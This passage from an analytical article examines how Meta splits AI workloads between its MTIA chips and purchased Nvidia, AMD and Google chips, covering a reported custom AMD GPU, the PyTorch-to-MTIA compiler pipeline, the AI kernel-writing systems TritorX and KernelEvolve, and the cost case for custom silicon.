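| Nvidia (GPUs) | Millions of GPUs under a February agreement, with no number for the October expansion | Announced in February, expanded in October | Training and serving the Muse models |

Meta's agreements with AMD and Broadcom each start with about a gigawatt, although AMD's looks several times as large overall. AMD (2026) announced the full 6 gigawatts as a plan covering several generations of GPUs. Asked by an analyst how firm the orders were, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that Meta had committed to the first gigawatt, according to the conference call transcript. The Broadcom agreement also continues beyond its first phase, to an unspecified number of gigawatts. These figures therefore can't show how Meta will eventually divide its spending.

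By late October, Meta had installed the first Helios racks, which hold 72 AMD GPUs each, and was testing them (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta*). Meta already had hundreds of megawatts of older AMD GPUs.

### How well the rule fits

Meta trains the Muse models on Nvidia GPUs, which fits the rule because those models change quickly and MTIA has no public record of training anything like them. Nvidia expects its chips to serve Muse too, which fits less obviously because Meta is designing MTIA 450 and 500 for generative inference. But neither chip is due in data centres before 2027, and people are already using Muse.

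Google's AI chips, called TPUs, may fill the same gap. Meta uses them to serve models in production through SGLang, a program for running language models, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. If Meta bought the TPUs because MTIA was not ready, it could later move some of their work to MTIA.

AMD's GPUs are the clearest exception. Meta uses them in production for training and for ranking and recommendation, which Meta has done longest and on the largest scale. 杨 (2026) reports in *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作* that the two companies have used AMD's MI350X to optimise recommendation models.

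Meta divides recommendation work between MTIA and purchased chips partly because the workload keeps changing. Meta has ranked ads for many years, but its most demanding ads models now need about five times as much arithmetic per candidate as they did in 2025. MTIA 200 suits the smaller models, while Meta trains GEM on GPUs and appears to serve the Adaptive Ranking Model on GPUs too.

Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026) report in *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* that Mark Zuckerberg has ordered that new systems work for the entire business, both recommendation and generative AI. This would conflict with choosing a different chip for each workload. Meta has not confirmed the order, and the article, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is openly critical of Meta's infrastructure managers.

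### The reported AMD chip for recommendation

The chip hardest to reconcile with the rule is a GPU that AMD is reportedly making for Meta's recommendation systems. AMD has confirmed that it is building a custom GPU for Meta based on its MI450 design, but it has not confirmed the chip's specifications or that the chip is meant for recommendation.

Ma and colleagues report that Meta's custom AMD Instinct MI400 has half the computing silicon of the standard version and half as many stacks of HBM, with eight layers of memory in each stack instead of twelve. Shilov (2026), in *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4*, gives the resulting capacity as 144 gigabytes, a third of the standard 432. The numbers are consistent, since half as many stacks with two-thirds as many layers hold a third as much. Both the design details and the capacity figure come from SemiAnalysis.

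In November, AMD launched a different chip, with less memory, under the name MI450X. Ma and colleagues had used that name in July for the full version. The table compares the reported chip with the two public ones, which Peddie (2026) describes in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*.

| | MI455X | MI450X | Reported chip for Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 432 GB | 288 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | About 11.7 TB/s, if each stack keeps its speed |
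| Computing silicon | Full | Full | Half |
| Specifications confirmed by AMD | Yes | Yes | No |

A GPU with so little memory could probably still suit recommendation because Meta would keep much of the embedding tables in the host computer's memory, which is cheaper. The Adaptive Ranking Model's tables approach a terabyte, which would fill seven of these GPUs but only three of the standard ones. Lookups read small, scattered pieces of data, so they need less bandwidth than a language model does. The host processor also does a lot of preparation for recommendation, and a smaller GPU leaves more host memory and processing power for each unit of GPU arithmetic.

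AMD's statements make the report more plausible. Su said the design started from the workloads that matter most to Meta, including those with the highest volume. Recommendation still made up most of Meta's inference in 2025. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, said the custom chip needed no additional tape-out, the step in which a company sends a finished design to the factory. AMD could avoid another tape-out by putting fewer of its existing chiplets in each package. But both statements could also fit a custom chip for language models.

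Ma and colleagues think the chip is a mistake. They report that Meta's recommendation infrastructure teams chose it before the company formed TBD Lab, the group that builds its most advanced models, and that the lab has no interest in it. Meta had made a similar choice with Nvidia's GB200. Most customers bought that system with two GPUs per host processor, but Meta ordered it with one, again to suit recommendation. SemiAnalysis estimates that this raised the total cost of ownership by 14%, and the language model teams could not use much of what the extra money bought. Meta went back to the standard configuration for the next generation.

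Those objections concern generative AI and don't explain why Meta would buy a chip for recommendation when it has MTIA. Timing is one possible reason. AMD planned to ship the custom GPU in the second half of 2026, while MTIA 400, the first MTIA chip suited to serving the largest recommendation models, will probably not reach data centres in large numbers before early 2027. Su also described the whole supply chain as tight, so Meta may need more chips than Broadcom and its manufacturer can deliver.

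The contract gives Meta another reason to buy AMD's GPUs because it includes a warrant, a right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares. Meta earns the first part of the warrant when AMD ships the first gigawatt of GPUs and the rest as Meta's purchases grow to 6 gigawatts, if AMD's share price also passes certain levels. Meta therefore has an incentive to use AMD's GPUs even for work that MTIA could do.

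If the report is accurate, Meta does not reserve stable, well-understood work for MTIA, and Meta can get a chip fitted to its workload without designing one, although AMD can only rearrange parts it has already developed.

### From PyTorch code to an MTIA program

Meta can divide work this way only if engineers can move a model between chips without rewriting it. Their PyTorch code describes the calculation, and other software handles the details of each chip.

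Suppose one layer of a ranking model multiplies the data for 512 candidates by a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix of parameters, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative results with zero. These sizes are illustrative. An engineer can write this layer in a few lines of PyTorch. The software that Meta describes then turns those lines into an MTIA program in several steps.

1. **Capture.** PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as it reaches it. With the command torch.compile, it instead records the operations, and the data that passes between them, as a graph.
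2. **Fusion.** MTIA's graph compiler builds on TorchInductor, PyTorch's standard compiler, and looks for operations to combine. The layer's results take up about a megabyte at 16 bits. Three separate operations would write that megabyte three times and read it back twice. A single combined operation writes it once.
3. **Triton code.** TorchInductor writes the combined operation as a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. It uses Triton, a language in which a program describes the work for one block of data. On MTIA 200, each of the 64 processing elements could take a block of 64 candidates and 128 results.
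4. **Machine code.** A second compiler translates the Triton code into instructions for the processing elements. It uses MLIR and LLVM, two common sets of tools for building compilers, with additions for MTIA. The inputs for one block would fill all 384 kilobytes of an element's memory, so the program has to bring them in a slice at a time.
5. **Tuning.** The software tries several ways of compiling the work and keeps the fastest.
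6. **Execution.** A runtime program on the host loads the result, assigns memory and schedules the kernels, along with any communication between chips.

Engineers start from the same PyTorch code for MTIA as for an Nvidia or AMD GPU, and later steps produce different instructions for each chip. Meta says a model can run on MTIA without being rewritten for it, but tuning the major ads model to run efficiently on MTIA 200 took eight months.

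Language models need another layer of software to manage requests. Meta uses vLLM, an open-source program that lets a new request join a batch as soon as another finishes, so the chip doesn't have to wait for the longest answer. Meta's vLLM plugin keeps this scheduling and replaces the operations that depend most on the hardware, such as FlashAttention, with versions for MTIA. It sends the rest of the model through torch.compile.

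Google is making the same kind of connection for its TPUs. SGLang and vLLM previously relied on JAX, Google's own AI framework, to run on them. According to Google's *TorchTPU*, developers using its new software of the same name should be able to select "tpu" at the start of a PyTorch program and leave the main logic unchanged. A Meta engineering director and two Google engineers presented the project at a PyTorch conference and called mixed fleets of chips "the new standard" (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, *Running PyTorch natively on Google TPUs*, 2026).

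AMD CEO Lisa Su estimated that at least 95% of the software work for Meta's custom GPU would carry over to AMD's other customers. Using the same tools for MTIA and purchased chips makes MTIA easier to adopt. It also makes MTIA easier to replace, because Meta can move a model to a purchased chip if that chip becomes cheaper for it.

### AI agents that write kernels

A new chip needs a working kernel for every PyTorch operation that a model uses. PyTorch has hundreds of operations, compilers don't produce good kernels for all of them, and few engineers know the chip well enough to write them. Meta has built two AI systems to do much of this work.

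Meta designed TritorX to cover as many operations as possible. A language model writes a kernel in Triton, and other programs check the code, compile it and run PyTorch's own tests on it. If something fails, the language model receives the error message and revises the kernel. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025), the paper on TritorX, reports kernels for 481 operations that passed all of their more than 20,000 tests. The system also works with simulated hardware, so Meta can prepare kernels before the first chips arrive, which is especially useful because it plans a new chip every six months.

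KernelEvolve searches for faster kernels by generating different versions, measuring them and using the results to decide what to try next. Language models have been trained on little public code for MTIA, so the system also gives them information about the hardware. The 2025 paper on KernelEvolve reports correct kernels for all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public test, and for 160 PyTorch operations on each of three hardware platforms. It also reports that work that used to take weeks now takes hours.

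In production, KernelEvolve raised the training throughput of one ads model on MTIA by more than 25%, so the same training would need about 20% fewer chips. Its gain of more than 60% for Andromeda was on Nvidia GPUs. Both figures are for single models, and Meta has not published an average.

The 481 kernels passed PyTorch's correctness tests, but they may be slow, and tests can't include every input that a real model will produce. Still, a slow kernel lets engineers run the whole model and see which parts are worth improving. Automation probably helps MTIA most at this early stage, because Nvidia's GPUs already have many kernels that people have refined for years. But the Andromeda result suggests that automation can speed up purchased chips just as much.

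### When a custom chip pays for itself

A custom chip saves money if the saving on each unit of work, multiplied by the amount of work, exceeds the cost of developing the chip and its software. Meta has not published its development cost, but suppose it is $1 billion. If MTIA saves 44%, as Meta reported for MTIA 200 on recommendation inference, it covers that cost once it replaces about $2.3 billion of purchased hardware and running costs. If it saves only 10%, it has to replace $10 billion.

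Meta buys enough chips to pass either threshold. AMD expects revenue in the double-digit billions of dollars for each gigawatt of GPUs, so a gigawatt of MTIA could replace more than $10 billion of purchases. At this scale, the saving matters more than the design cost. The six-month schedule makes MTIA harder to justify financially, because Meta has to pay for more designs and each has less time to earn back its cost, although the shared chiplets and racks help.

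Meta saves money partly by avoiding the profit that a company like Nvidia makes on each chip, but Broadcom also has to make a profit on MTIA. In 2025 Meta bought the chip startup Rivos, whose engineers could reduce its dependence on Broadcom by managing manufacturing and testing themselves. Ma and colleagues put the price at more than $2.5 billion and say Meta could have built such a team for perhaps $100 million a year. Meta then extended its partnership with Broadcom for several more generations.

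AMD's warrant also narrows the gap, because it works much like a discount on its GPUs. An analyst on the February call valued it at roughly $30 billion, or $5 billion for each of the 6 gigawatts. If a gigawatt of AMD's GPUs costs $20 billion, again an invented figure, the warrant would cut the price by a quarter. An MTIA chip that was 44% cheaper than the GPU at full price would then be only about 25% cheaper. The warrant's value depends on AMD's share price and on how much Meta buys. Su disputed the analyst's suggestion that AMD was giving away as much as it gained.

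Having its own chips may have helped Meta get such terms, since a customer with an alternative can bargain harder. But AMD had already agreed to a similar warrant with OpenAI, so the size of Meta's order may have been enough to get them.

The larger risk is that models change before the chips have paid for themselves. A 44% saving leaves a lot of room for error. Meta pays 56 cents for work that would otherwise cost a dollar, so, leaving aside development costs, it breaks even if the chips do 56% of the work it expected. With a 10% saving, they have to do 90%. A standard GPU is less risky because Meta can give it other work. The reported AMD chip would lose some of that advantage, since TBD Lab does not want it for language models.

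Software can also stop a project before any chip exists. Yee Jiun Song gave cost as a reason for cancelling Olympus, and Ma and colleagues report that the hardware design was also too ambitious and the software was far from ready. Olympus was to use GPU technology from Rivos, which engineers program differently from MTIA. Ma and colleagues say that Meta now plans to finish designing Phoebe, another chip with Rivos technology, in 2028, although some employees believe Meta could cancel it too. Meanwhile, Meta is keeping its existing architecture through a future MTIA 600, so its engineers can keep building on their current compilers and kernels.
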